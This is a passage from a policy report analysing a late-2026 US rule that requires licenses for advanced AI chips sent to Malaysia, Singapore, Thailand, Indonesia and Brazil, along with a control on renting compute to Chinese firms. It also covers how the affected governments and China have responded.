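TPP measures speed, not the amount of computing done. Read literally, the control would cover a Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend but not one that rented 700 for five years, although the second would do far more computing.

It is also unclear how operators should count several small Chinese customers. BIS's summary uses "an entity" when describing the original shipment and "companies" when describing later changes of use. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s from one data center, none comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it, and a cautious operator would count them together.

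BIS counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make it easier to measure how much those customers use, though it would not reduce that amount.

### Why are recommendation systems exempt?

BIS excludes "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. It says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models, which it fears could help with weapons development and cyberattacks.

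ByteDance would benefit from the exclusion because TikTok depends on recommending videos, but the exclusion would not cover everything ByteDance planned to do in Malaysia. If it rented 1,000 B200s and used half of them for TikTok's recommendations, training a chatbot on the other 500 would still require a license, because they would provide 18 million TPP.

A customer could use the same chips to run recommendations during the day and train a language model at night, and the operator might not notice. Cloud companies often avoid looking closely at what their customers run, partly because customers want to keep their data private. To rely on the exclusion safely, an operator would need contract terms or monitoring that gave it some confidence about what its customers were running.

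The exclusion could cover a large amount of computing power. ChinaTalk guesses that recommendation systems in China need the equivalent of 30,000 H100s running continuously, about 40 times the threshold. Much of that work uses other kinds of chips inside China, so the figure is weak evidence of demand in Southeast Asia. But it suggests that a large Chinese social media company could plausibly describe quite a big rental as recommendation work.

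### What must existing providers do by 17 February 2027?

Data centers that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies before the rule was published must get a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so whether they can continue also depends on how quickly BIS processes applications.

BIS says it will review applications case by case, so operators cannot count on approval. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing power under contracts of five to seven years. If BIS refuses a license, an operator could reduce the customer's share to 12 million TPP or less, but that would effectively end the contract for a customer the size of ByteDance.

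An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This suggests BIS might cut off its supply of new chips, which would seriously threaten a growing cloud company but matter less to an operator that already has the chips it needs. BIS does not say in its summary whether it would also treat the continuing rental as a violation. It mentions the exclusion for recommendation systems directly after the deadline, so the exclusion presumably covers existing providers too.

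### How do the two controls combine in Johor?

A locally owned data center in Johor can need a license when its chips arrive, and again when a Chinese customer's use passes the threshold. The table shows how this changes with the customers of a Malaysian company that has no Chinese or American parent and wants 800 B200s, assuming no license exception applies. A rental of 400 B200s comes to 14.4 million TPP, and a rental of 300 comes to 10.8 million.

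| Situation | License because the chips go to Malaysia? | License because of the Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| All the customers are Malaysian | Yes, for the supplier | No |
| The supplier knows that a Chinese AI developer will rent 400 chips | Yes, for the supplier | Yes, for the supplier |
| The supplier knows that the developer, the only Chinese customer, will rent 300 chips | Yes, for the supplier | No |
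| The developer rents 400 chips a year after they arrive | The supplier already has it | Yes, for the data center's owner or operator |
| The chips arrived in 2025, and the developer was already renting 400 | No, unless someone sells or transfers them | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| A Chinese online shop rents 400 chips only for recommendations | Yes, for the supplier | No |

When both requirements apply to one shipment, the supplier may be able to request both permissions in a single application. It would still have to satisfy BIS that the servers are likely to stay in Johor and that the Chinese developer's use of them there is acceptable. A well-guarded data center might meet the first condition but not the second.

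If an American company owned the data center, its supplier would not need the first license. Stan says this exemption depends on monthly reports. The second requirement would still apply.

### Why might BIS want both?

The simplest reason is that the two controls address different risks. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers could still sell its servers to a smuggler, and the control on data centers would not make BIS check the company before the chips arrived. An honest company that never lets a server leave the building could still rent all its chips to ByteDance.

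Requiring a license at shipment may also make the rental control easier to apply, because BIS can't easily ask a data center about its Chinese customers if it doesn't know the data center exists. King is not aware of any cloud provider that tells the US government how much it rents to Chinese companies. If a company had to apply to ship chips to Johor, BIS would at least learn who owns them and where they are supposed to be. According to PC Gamer, a former Commerce official made a similar point about the Indonesian deal, saying that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the buyer, while the Trump administration had left such checks to companies.

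BIS can also attach conditions to a license. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has used individual licenses and agreements to impose many of the safeguards that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. When the administration authorized chips for certain Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), requires recipients to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS could require a data center in Johor to do the same, or to report any new Chinese customer, but it has not said that it will.

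A drawback of this overlap is that a Malaysian company serving only Malaysian hospitals has to wait for a license even though it presents no remote access problem. The only justification for the delay is the risk that the chips will leave Malaysia. BIS evidently does not think it needs both licenses everywhere, because a Japanese company supplying Tencent faces only the control on data centers.

Restricting rental could also increase smuggling, because a Chinese developer that can no longer rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy smuggled ones. BIS therefore had grounds to tighten its checks on shipments at the same time.

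## Why these five countries and not others?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, but it apparently gives no evidence for any of them. The list is easier to understand as an addition to older lists than as a ranking of the riskiest countries. Shipments to Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, for example, already needed a license. Among the countries without such a requirement, BIS seems to have picked ones with smuggling cases, large data center projects for Chinese companies, or both. This inference doesn't explain every omission, especially Taiwan's.

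### What BIS has and has not said

In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In the background section it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a different claim, because a country could have twice the usual risk and still lose too few chips to justify requiring licenses. BIS must have had some limit in mind when it called the risk unacceptable, but neither passage gives that limit or explains what a normal risk would be.

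The rest of the rule does not seem to explain the choice of countries. It contains no country-by-country account of the evidence, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, found in the rule a general concern about equipment reaching sensitive companies and countries without permission, but no mention of any Brazilian company or instance of diversion in Brazil. The Brazilian Report also complains, in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), that the rule "never explains why" Brazil is on the list.

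It is also unclear who chose the five countries. Johnson attributes the finding about them to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. But BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and its press release discusses only remote access, not the five countries. Supporters in Congress have also focused on remote access. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" but did not discuss the choice of countries.

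The US government may have good reasons to keep some of its evidence secret. It has an open criminal investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and it may have intelligence about other buyers. That would justify withholding the details of cases, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the criteria. BIS could say, without revealing anything about a suspect, that it looks at factors such as unexplained imports or a government's power to seize servers.

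### How well do three possible explanations fit?

The table compares the five countries on known smuggling, Chinese use of local data centers, and rapid data center growth. Before November 2026, the US did not enforce a license requirement in any of the five for buyers without a Chinese parent company.

| Country | Known smuggling cases | Chinese use of local data centers | Rapid data center growth |
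|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Charges and a seizure | Well documented | Yes |
| Singapore | Charges | Reported, with few details | Limited by the government |
| Thailand | Charges | Investment announced, chips unknown | Yes |
| Indonesia | None known | Well documented | Yes |
| Brazil | None known | Data center under construction, chips unknown | Yes |

Smuggling is the explanation closest to BIS's own words. It explains the inclusion of Malaysia and Singapore, but explains Thailand's less well and does not explain Indonesia's or Brazil's unless the government has unpublished information. Even in 2025, smuggling cases do not seem to have determined which countries were listed. The draft rule that Bloomberg described that July covered Malaysia and Thailand but not Singapore, although Singapore had already charged three people over servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

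Chinese use of data centers would explain the choice of more of these countries. All five host large data centers linked to Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, according to *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips*, a report by the Brazilian news agency Folhapress in Bahia Notícias. Bloomberg identified four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion for Asian operators that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. But a link to a Chinese company does not show that a data center has advanced American chips, since some of these sites may use Chinese chips or older American ones.

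A bigger problem with this explanation is that BIS wrote a separate control for renting chips to Chinese companies, and that control applies in every country. If rental had been the only concern, BIS would not have needed a list of countries.

Chinese data centers could still affect the risk of smuggling. A smuggler who orders 2,000 chips needs a believable reason for wanting them, and a data center with a large Chinese customer provides one. The Information's disputed report about DeepSeek described smugglers using foreign data centers as similar cover. If BIS found that account credible, it might reasonably count a country's Chinese-linked data centers as a diversion risk even without a criminal case there. This would be the best argument for listing Indonesia.

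Data center growth alone explains less of the choice. Construction is booming in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but Singapore has limited new data centers since 2019 because they use so much electricity and land. Singapore matters to the chip trade more for its dealers and regional offices. Many countries that BIS left out are also growing rapidly. Growth does make smuggling harder to notice, however. An order for 5,000 AI chips would look strange in a country that buys 500 a year, but in Johor it might pass for an ordinary project.

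One report suggests that growth mattered to officials. According to Folhapress, the Commerce Department told technology companies that it might also list Norway and some Middle Eastern countries, which are popular places to build data centers. Smuggling would not easily explain listing Norway, which does not appear in the main public smuggling cases. But no other outlet seems to have confirmed the report, and its claim that all these countries will still need licenses, with a presumption of approval, looks doubtful for Norway. The claim makes sense for the Gulf states, which were already in a controlled group, but nothing in the rule's summary would require a license for Norway.

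### Why Brazil?

Brazil is the hardest of the five to explain. It is the only one outside Southeast Asia, it is far from China, and it has no known smuggling case. No US official seems to have said publicly why it is on the list.

To explain Brazil's inclusion, Brazilian commentators mostly point to a data center that ByteDance is developing in Pecém, a port in the northeastern state of Ceará. The Brazilian Report calls it the most likely explanation. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, argues that the rule is aimed at the computing power Brazil wants to sell abroad, and uses the ByteDance project as the main example. The project is large enough to attract attention in Washington. Banks had been considering a $1.2 billion loan for it and are now reassessing the risk, although construction continues, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos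 EUA; entenda* (2026).

The timing of the project fits, but BIS could control most of what might happen there without listing Brazil. The older license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies would cover chips that ByteDance bought itself, and the new data center control would cover any large rental for training AI models.

Listing Brazil makes a difference for the Pecém project if a Brazilian company owns the chips and ByteDance uses them only to recommend videos on TikTok. BIS exempts recommendation systems from the data center control, so if Brazil were not listed, a supplier could send thousands of chips to Pecém without applying for a license. With the listing, BIS learns about the shipment in advance and can ask how the operator will stop anyone from using the chips for something else. BIS has not given this as a reason for listing Brazil, but it is one of the few ways the listing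 would affect the project.

Brazil's imports might also have worried officials. Brazil imported $6.8 billion of semiconductors and related products between January and September 2026, 51 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to an industry association cited by Folhapress. The category includes memory as well as the processors that data centers use, so we can't tell from this figure how many AI chips Brazil bought. The figure also doesn't track whether any of those chips were re-exported.

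Queiroz describes the listing as preventive and says it is not public proof that Brazilian companies sent chips to China. That is a fair description on the available evidence. Prevention can be a sensible policy, because by the time a smuggling case emerges, the chips have gone. But it also affects buyers whom nobody suspects of smuggling. Brazil's government plans to spend about R$1 billion on computing for a national scientific laboratory, and its suppliers may now need US permission to deliver the chips.

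### Countries that BIS left off the list

Chips sent to some countries outside these five also need a license. The older requirement for the D groups still applies and covers countries including Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS kept the requirement for these higher-risk countries when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

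The next table shows how the country groups apply to some places that readers might expect this report to cover. It assumes the buyer has no Chinese parent company and no Chinese customers.

| Place | License needed because of the destination? | Why compare it with the five? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Yes, through D:1 | It is close to China and to the four listed countries in Southeast Asia |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, through D:4 | It has very large data center plans |
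| Saudi Arabia | Yes, through D:4 | It has very large data center plans |
| Taiwan | No | Prosecutors there have charged nine people in a smuggling case |
| Japan | No | Tencent made a deal to rent 15,000 advanced chips there |
| India | No | Its data center industry is growing fast |
| Philippines | No | Smugglers could use it instead of its neighbors |

The list does not favor Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia by leaving them out, because chips sent there already required a license. BIS could still favor some countries when it reviews applications. Folhapress reports that Gulf countries will have a presumption of approval, while BIS will review applications for Brazil one by one and may consider how well Brazil can police its own chip trade. The presumption of approval matches BIS's 2023 policy for most buyers in D:1 and D:4. If the report is also right about Brazil, a Brazilian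 bank will face a stricter test than a similar bank in Abu Dhabi, even though BIS put the Emirates in a group meant for missile proliferation concerns.

Taiwan is the hardest omission to explain if the list is based on smuggling cases. More servers allegedly reached China in the Keelung case than Malaysia's customs officers seized. BIS may have been reluctant to require licenses for Taiwan because it makes most of the chips and many of the servers. BIS might also trust Taiwan's authorities more because they prosecuted the case, but this is less convincing since Singapore has also brought charges and is on the list.

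Alliances could partly explain which countries are listed. The AI Diffusion Rule put Japan and Taiwan in its top tier and all five listed countries in the middle one. But India and the Philippines, which aren't listed, were in the middle tier too. The EAR's groups of trusted partners don't fully explain the list either, since Singapore is in A:6 alongside Taiwan. India may have been left off because it had no well-known rental deal like those in Malaysia and Indonesia, or because BIS wanted to avoid a quarrel with a large and friendly country. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

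Japan's omission is easier to explain if BIS was concerned mainly with smuggling. Tencent rented the chips it used there, and the data center control now covers such deals even in countries that are not on the list. However, the same reasoning would have kept Indonesia off the list, because its best-known case was also a rental.

### Objections to the selection

Critics object first that BIS gave no criteria for choosing these countries. Bureaucracy Times points out that being a center of electronics trade or having a growing digital economy does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. A defender of the rule could reply that BIS accused nobody of tolerating it, and that the list is about risk, which can be high even in a well-governed port simply because so many goods pass through it. This is a good reply for Singapore, but it doesn't help governments decide what to change. Because BIS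 has not explained what made Indonesia's risk unacceptable, the Indonesian government cannot tell whether it should hire more customs inspectors, discourage Chinese tenants, or do something else.

Bureaucracy Times also asks how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing its existing rules better. BIS has a stronger answer to this question, because a license application identifies the buyer before the chips ship. But that argument applies equally to the Philippines and would support requiring licenses almost everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule had such a requirement, which the Trump administration rejected.

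Suspicions of political motives come largely from the timing. According to C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), the rule appeared days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, while Lutnick faced growing criticism over chip sales to China. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive (he has since returned) after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. C-Level Folha says the scandal added momentum to the rule.

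The Megaspeed scandal cannot explain the whole list, since the Commerce Department had reportedly drafted the requirements for Malaysia and Thailand sixteen months earlier. It could more plausibly explain why the government acted in November, and perhaps why Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, was added. It does not explain why Indonesia and Brazil were included.

A more practical objection is that smugglers will move to countries that aren't on the list. This may have happened in 2023. That November, BIS began to require licenses for Vietnam but not for Singapore or Malaysia, and Singapore's prosecutors allege that the Aperia defendants began making false statements to server makers the same month. The timing is weak evidence, because Singapore and Malaysia were already major electronics hubs and smugglers might have chosen them anyway.

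The usual reply to the concern that smugglers will move to other countries is that the Secretary of Commerce can add those countries. Smugglers who move also need new front companies, new warehouses and suppliers who will believe a large order from an unfamiliar place. A sudden order for $500 million of servers from a country with few data centers should make a supplier suspicious. Such an order would be easier to hide in India or Japan, where real demand is high.

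## How have the five governments and China responded?

Malaysia has told its data centers to comply with the November 2026 rule, and Singapore has offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. Both are still negotiating with the United States. China has condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures. The responses of Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are much less clear, because international coverage has focused on the other three governments.

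### Malaysia tells its data centers to comply

Malaysia's government became more willing to look for smuggled chips in the week before the rule. On 10 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Three days later, the ministry said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling and checking with customs whether anyone had reexported chips.

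Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that day there was no sign of Megaspeed moving chips out of Malaysia. He added that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but that Malaysia would collaborate. Singapore's home affairs minister had said in March 2025 that his government had asked Malaysia for information about servers in a fraud case. Both statements can be true if that request was informal, or if Anwar was speaking only about Megaspeed.

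On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysian minister Johari said that data center operators should comply with it. In AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he called advanced chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". His reaction was mild, given that the United States had just called Malaysia a diversion risk. He may have preferred a strict rule to an uncertain one, since lenders were already waiting for the US government to settle its policy.

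Johari still wanted the United States to explain the licensing requirements and how it treats data centers that serve third parties, and his government was asking the US embassy and American trade officials for details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). BIS has not settled some questions about third parties, such as whether the exemption covers chips that a Malaysian operator buys for an American tenant.

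He also said the ministry would notify all 117 approved data center projects in Malaysia, some operating and others under construction, once Washington officially communicated the requirements. But the rule took effect without any such notice. A supplier that sent new servers to a Malaysian company on 20 November needed a license, unless an exception or the allowance for goods in transit applied, even if the ministry had not notified the buyer.

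On 1 December, Ariffin (2026) reported in *US chip curbs* that Malaysia was still seeking clarification before implementing export controls on high-end chips. This could delay Malaysia's own measures, but it does not affect the US requirement, which already binds the companies that ship or transfer the chips.

Malaysia has told data centers not to do business with the Megaspeed entities that the United States blacklisted in November, which may go further than US law requires. Reuters, in AsiaOne, describes this as a request, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes it as an order to all 117 projects not to host the seven listed companies or lease capacity to them. If the blacklist is the Entity List, it restricts the supply of US-controlled goods to those companies but does not in itself forbid data centers from renting them space.

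### Malaysia's export permits and its request for a list of importers

Since July 2025, anyone sending American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit. The government introduced this requirement after allegations of smuggling earlier that year, and well before BIS put Malaysia on the list.

The permit lets Malaysia act against smugglers without enforcing American law. If a company in Kuala Lumpur ships H100s to Shanghai without a permit, it breaks a Malaysian rule, and prosecutors don't have to prove anything about US licenses. Customs officers have at least shown they can find chips leaving the country, because they made their October seizure at an airport, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

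But Teoh points out that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and doesn't require data centers to disclose who uses them. The government hears from companies that apply for permits to export chips, but smugglers won't apply, and it has no reliable list of the companies that brought chips in.

Johari asked in parliament on 1 December how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He said Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. According to AsiaOne, the request is meant to help prevent companies from sending the chips on to other countries.

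The US government may not have a complete list to give. Before 19 November, most suppliers could ship to Malaysia without applying for a license, so BIS would have to compile much of the list from the records of Nvidia, the server makers and their dealers. It will know more about later shipments, because suppliers must now apply for a license or, if the shipment is going to an exempt American company, report it. US law generally keeps license information confidential, but it lets the government disclose it when that serves the national interest, and helping Malaysia find smuggled servers would seem to qualify.

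Malaysia could also collect importers' names itself, without American cooperation, by requiring a permit for imports as it already does for exports. The permits would not identify who imported chips in 2024 or 2025, so Johari would still have reason to ask for American records.

Malaysia is reviewing past shipments. Sim Tze Tzin, the deputy trade minister, announced the review on 19 November and said that local authorities would carry it out under Malaysian law, according to Alhadjri and Zain. A day earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had reexported chips in violation of US rules, and that it needed names and shipping manifests before it could proceed.

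Applying Malaysian law could limit what the review achieves. Much of the smuggling alleged in the Singaporean and American cases took place before Malaysia introduced a specific permit requirement for American AI chips in July 2025. The review might find that some servers went on to China and still conclude that the companies involved broke no Malaysian law, unless they lied on customs forms or violated a more general control. The US government would probably not be satisfied with that result, even though it would meet the review's terms.

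### Did Anwar accept the US rule?

On the day Johari asked for the list, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition on American companies but not on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times headline presented this as agreement to the "US chip export rule for American firms", but the published rule does not contain the condition Anwar described.

Anwar said the United States had required chips that American companies make in Malaysia to be exported only to the United States. The table compares the requirement he described with the license requirement that took effect on 19 November.

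| | Published license requirement | Condition that Anwar described |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Advanced AI chips going to Malaysia or changing hands there | Chips that American companies produce in Malaysia |
| Restriction | The seller needs a US license | The producer can export only to the United States |
| Treatment of American companies | They can receive chips without a license if the seller reports the shipment | They have to accept the restriction |

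Anwar was talking about chips leaving Malaysia and a burden on American companies, whereas the BIS rule controls chips entering Malaysia and makes things easier for American companies there. Under the published rule, a factory in Penang doesn't need a destination-based license to send finished AI chips to Japan, although other controls might apply.

Anwar may have been describing a separate demand made in trade negotiations. He said he had explained Malaysia's position to President Trump in Manila, to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. Greer's office negotiates over tariffs and market access and does not issue export licenses. Anwar also said the condition was "subject to the existing agreements", without saying which ones. He compared it to a Saudi investor producing oil in Malaysia and wanting it processed in Saudi Arabia, which suggests that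 he did mean a condition on where factories send their output.

Or he may have garbled the exemption, which also depends on whether a company is American. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) shows that Singapore's government had described the exemption accurately two weeks earlier.

Anwar does not seem to have clarified the matter since. On 6 December he described the restrictions in yet another way, saying they involved American chipmakers that deal with China or sell chips to it, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). That sounds more like the older controls on China than the new requirement for Malaysia.

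Whatever he meant, his refusal does not conflict with the published rule. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips there for their own markets, and the rule contains no such condition. He did not object to the exemption that lets an American cloud company receive chips more easily than a Malaysian or Japanese one, so his speech is only weak evidence of how Malaysia regards it.

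A real conflict would be more likely over renting chips to Chinese AI developers. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. Anwar has not promised to protect that business in any remarks reported so far, but he has tried to keep good relations with Beijing. In a late November interview, he said the US restrictions would not affect Malaysia's ties with China and that Malaysia was not leaning toward either power, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties*, 2026).

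### Singapore offers checks but won't enforce US law

Singapore's trade and digital development ministries issued a joint statement the day after the announcement. They said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope and implementation with American authorities. They also said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

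Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this on 17 November in Manila, but promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to evade such controls or that break Singaporean law. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong made a similar promise the next day.

Wong offered different help depending on where the chips are. If companies use them in Singapore, the government can arrange for American officials to inspect them, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). If a company records a sale in Singapore but the chips go elsewhere, the government has "no control, no visibility over how these chips are used", Wong told reporters in Beijing on 21 November. *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (Yew, 2026)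 quotes him as saying that Singapore could share information about such sales, but "we can't enforce on their behalf".

Singapore can reasonably say that its inspectors can't enter a data center in Johor. But most of the known allegations involve servers that left Singapore, so inspecting the chips still there would do little to address them. Singapore could probably help American investigators more by sharing information. It can find out who registered a company, who paid for the servers and what the buyer told the supplier, even when it can't tell where the servers are now.

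Wong expected the rule to have some effect on trade passing through Singapore but thought the country could manage it. He said the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Much of this trade should be unaffected by the listing, because the license requirement depends on where the chips go, not on who is invoiced.

Singapore's government is more concerned about chips for companies and data centers in the country. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said on 17 November that the government wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She discussed this with Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, and the two sides agreed to work on practical arrangements.

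Neither government has explained what trusted access would involve. It could mean faster licenses for companies that Singapore has checked, or a list of approved buyers like the "validated end users" in the AI Diffusion Rule. Either would mostly restore the access these companies had before 19 November, in return for more inspection. Wong said he was confident that Singapore could get the chips it needed because of its strong relationship with the United States.

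That relationship has recently been somewhat strained. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in the case involving Super Micro. This is only Singapore's account, and American investigators might have had good reasons to hold back, since they were preparing their own criminal cases. Teo said the two governments had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Singapore's complaint is much like Johari's. Both governments are under American pressure to deal with smuggling and say they lack information that Americans could give them.

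Wong also raised this in Beijing, just after meeting China's premier, Li Qiang. He welcomed Chinese investment but called the abuse of Singapore's position to evade US controls a "real concern". Yew connects the remark to "Singapore-washing", in which companies use Singapore to hide their Chinese links or route business through the country.

### Tariffs and the search for a common position

The Southeast Asian governments are negotiating about chips while trying to avoid new American tariffs. On 25 November, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer found that 14 economies had unreasonable trade practices connected with excess manufacturing capacity, and the Trump administration used this finding to propose tariffs on them. The 14 include Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but not Brazil, according to Prokerala's *Singapore PM calls US excess-capacity tariff case 'misguided and wrong'*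 (2026).

Wong said the tariff on Singapore's goods could rise to as much as 20 percent. In a video message on 30 November, he said Singapore would seek a lower rate but would not give up control of its economic and trade policies in exchange, as Subhani (2026) reported in *US claims of Singapore’s excess capacity are ‘misguided and wrong’*. He was speaking about tariffs, not chips, but BIS has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rule. A government that refuses to help stop smuggling could therefore face those restrictions on top of tariffs.

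Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had already promised to work with Washington on export controls. Trump and Anwar included this cooperation in their joint statement when they signed a trade agreement in October 2025, and the United States issued similar statements with Indonesia in July 2025 and with Thailand that October. American negotiators can cite these statements, but Malaysia's promise doesn't require it to inspect a particular data center or hand over a particular record. It is also unclear how much weight either side still gives the statements now that Washington is proposing new tariffs on all three countries.

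At a leaders' meeting on 5 December, Malaysia and Singapore discussed a joint strategy on tariffs and chip restrictions, and Anwar said the two countries had to accept current global realities and work closely to reduce the effects on their economies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia Singapura rangka strategi berkait tarif sekatan cip* (2026).

The next day, Anwar called the chip restrictions "quite worrying", although he said the situation was under control. He told Johari and Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, to ask chipmakers how the restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers might be at risk, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). This again suggests that he was thinking mainly about factories, since data centers employ few people once they are running. BIS has kept a license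 exception that should let chip companies keep sending unfinished AI chips to Malaysia for packaging.

Anwar also wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position. That may be difficult, because the rule affects its members differently. Suppliers already needed licenses for Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Burma. The Philippines is not on the list and might attract data centers that would otherwise have gone to Johor. The four newly listed members would find it easier to agree, and they could ask for something specific, such as published criteria for leaving the list.

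### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Anwar planned to discuss the restrictions with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, and wanted all the affected ASEAN members to respond jointly, according to Muhammad (2026), in *Anwar to discuss US chips restrictions with Indonesian president*. Malaysia's hope for a joint response doesn't establish that Indonesia agrees, and no statement by Prabowo's government on the rule is widely known abroad.

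Thailand's position is similarly unclear. Its government has much the same reasons to cooperate as Malaysia's, since it also faces possible tariffs and has a growing data center industry. Its interests differ in that American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips through Thailand. Thai officials would therefore have to answer specific allegations if they asked to leave the list, while Indonesia could point out that it has no known smuggling case.

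Brazil could make the same argument, but it would have to do so separately because it is outside ASEAN. Its government also has a direct interest as a buyer, because it wants computing power for a national scientific laboratory. As with Indonesia and Thailand, the lack of a well-known official response doesn't show that Brazil accepts the rule. Governments often raise such complaints privately, and all five can submit public comments to BIS until 19 January 2027.

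### China threatens countermeasures

China objected on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. Guo said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

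The commerce ministry was more explicit, saying China would take "countermeasures" if the United States insisted on going its own way, but also calling for consultation and cooperation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries argued that the rule went against understandings the two countries had already reached. In the published accounts, neither ministry responded to the allegations of smuggling.

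China probably cares more about the control on renting computing power than about the license requirement for the five countries. Chinese-owned data centers in Malaysia already needed licenses for advanced chips, so adding Malaysia to the list changed little for them. The rental control threatens large deals such as ByteDance's. This fits the commerce ministry's complaint that the United States was interfering in business between Chinese companies and companies elsewhere.

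The commerce ministry's condition, read literally, was met when the rule took effect on 19 November. But "going its own way" is vague enough that China can decide when that has happened, and neither ministry named a product, a company or a date. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so China had reason not to commit itself to a specific response.

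## What does the requirement cost data center operators and chip sellers?

By early December 2026, the main visible effects were stalled loans, lower share prices and a reported halt in shipments of Nvidia servers to four of the five countries. It's too early to say how much computing capacity the license requirement will delay or prevent. Its effects are also hard to isolate because lenders had begun to hold back before the rule came out, and the separate control on renting to Chinese companies affects many of the same businesses.

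### How much is at stake?

Malaysia has the most to lose. Its government has approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) of data center investment since 2021 (Latiff and Kok, 2026, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*). That figure is probably the source of reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion. But companies may take years to spend the approved money, and may never spend some of it.

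Comparable totals are harder to find elsewhere, so the figures in the table shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Country | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $95 billion | Investment the government has approved since 2021 |
| Thailand | $22.6 billion | Investment in 42 data centers, as of February 2026 |
| Indonesia | $2.81 billion | Size of the data center market in 2025 |
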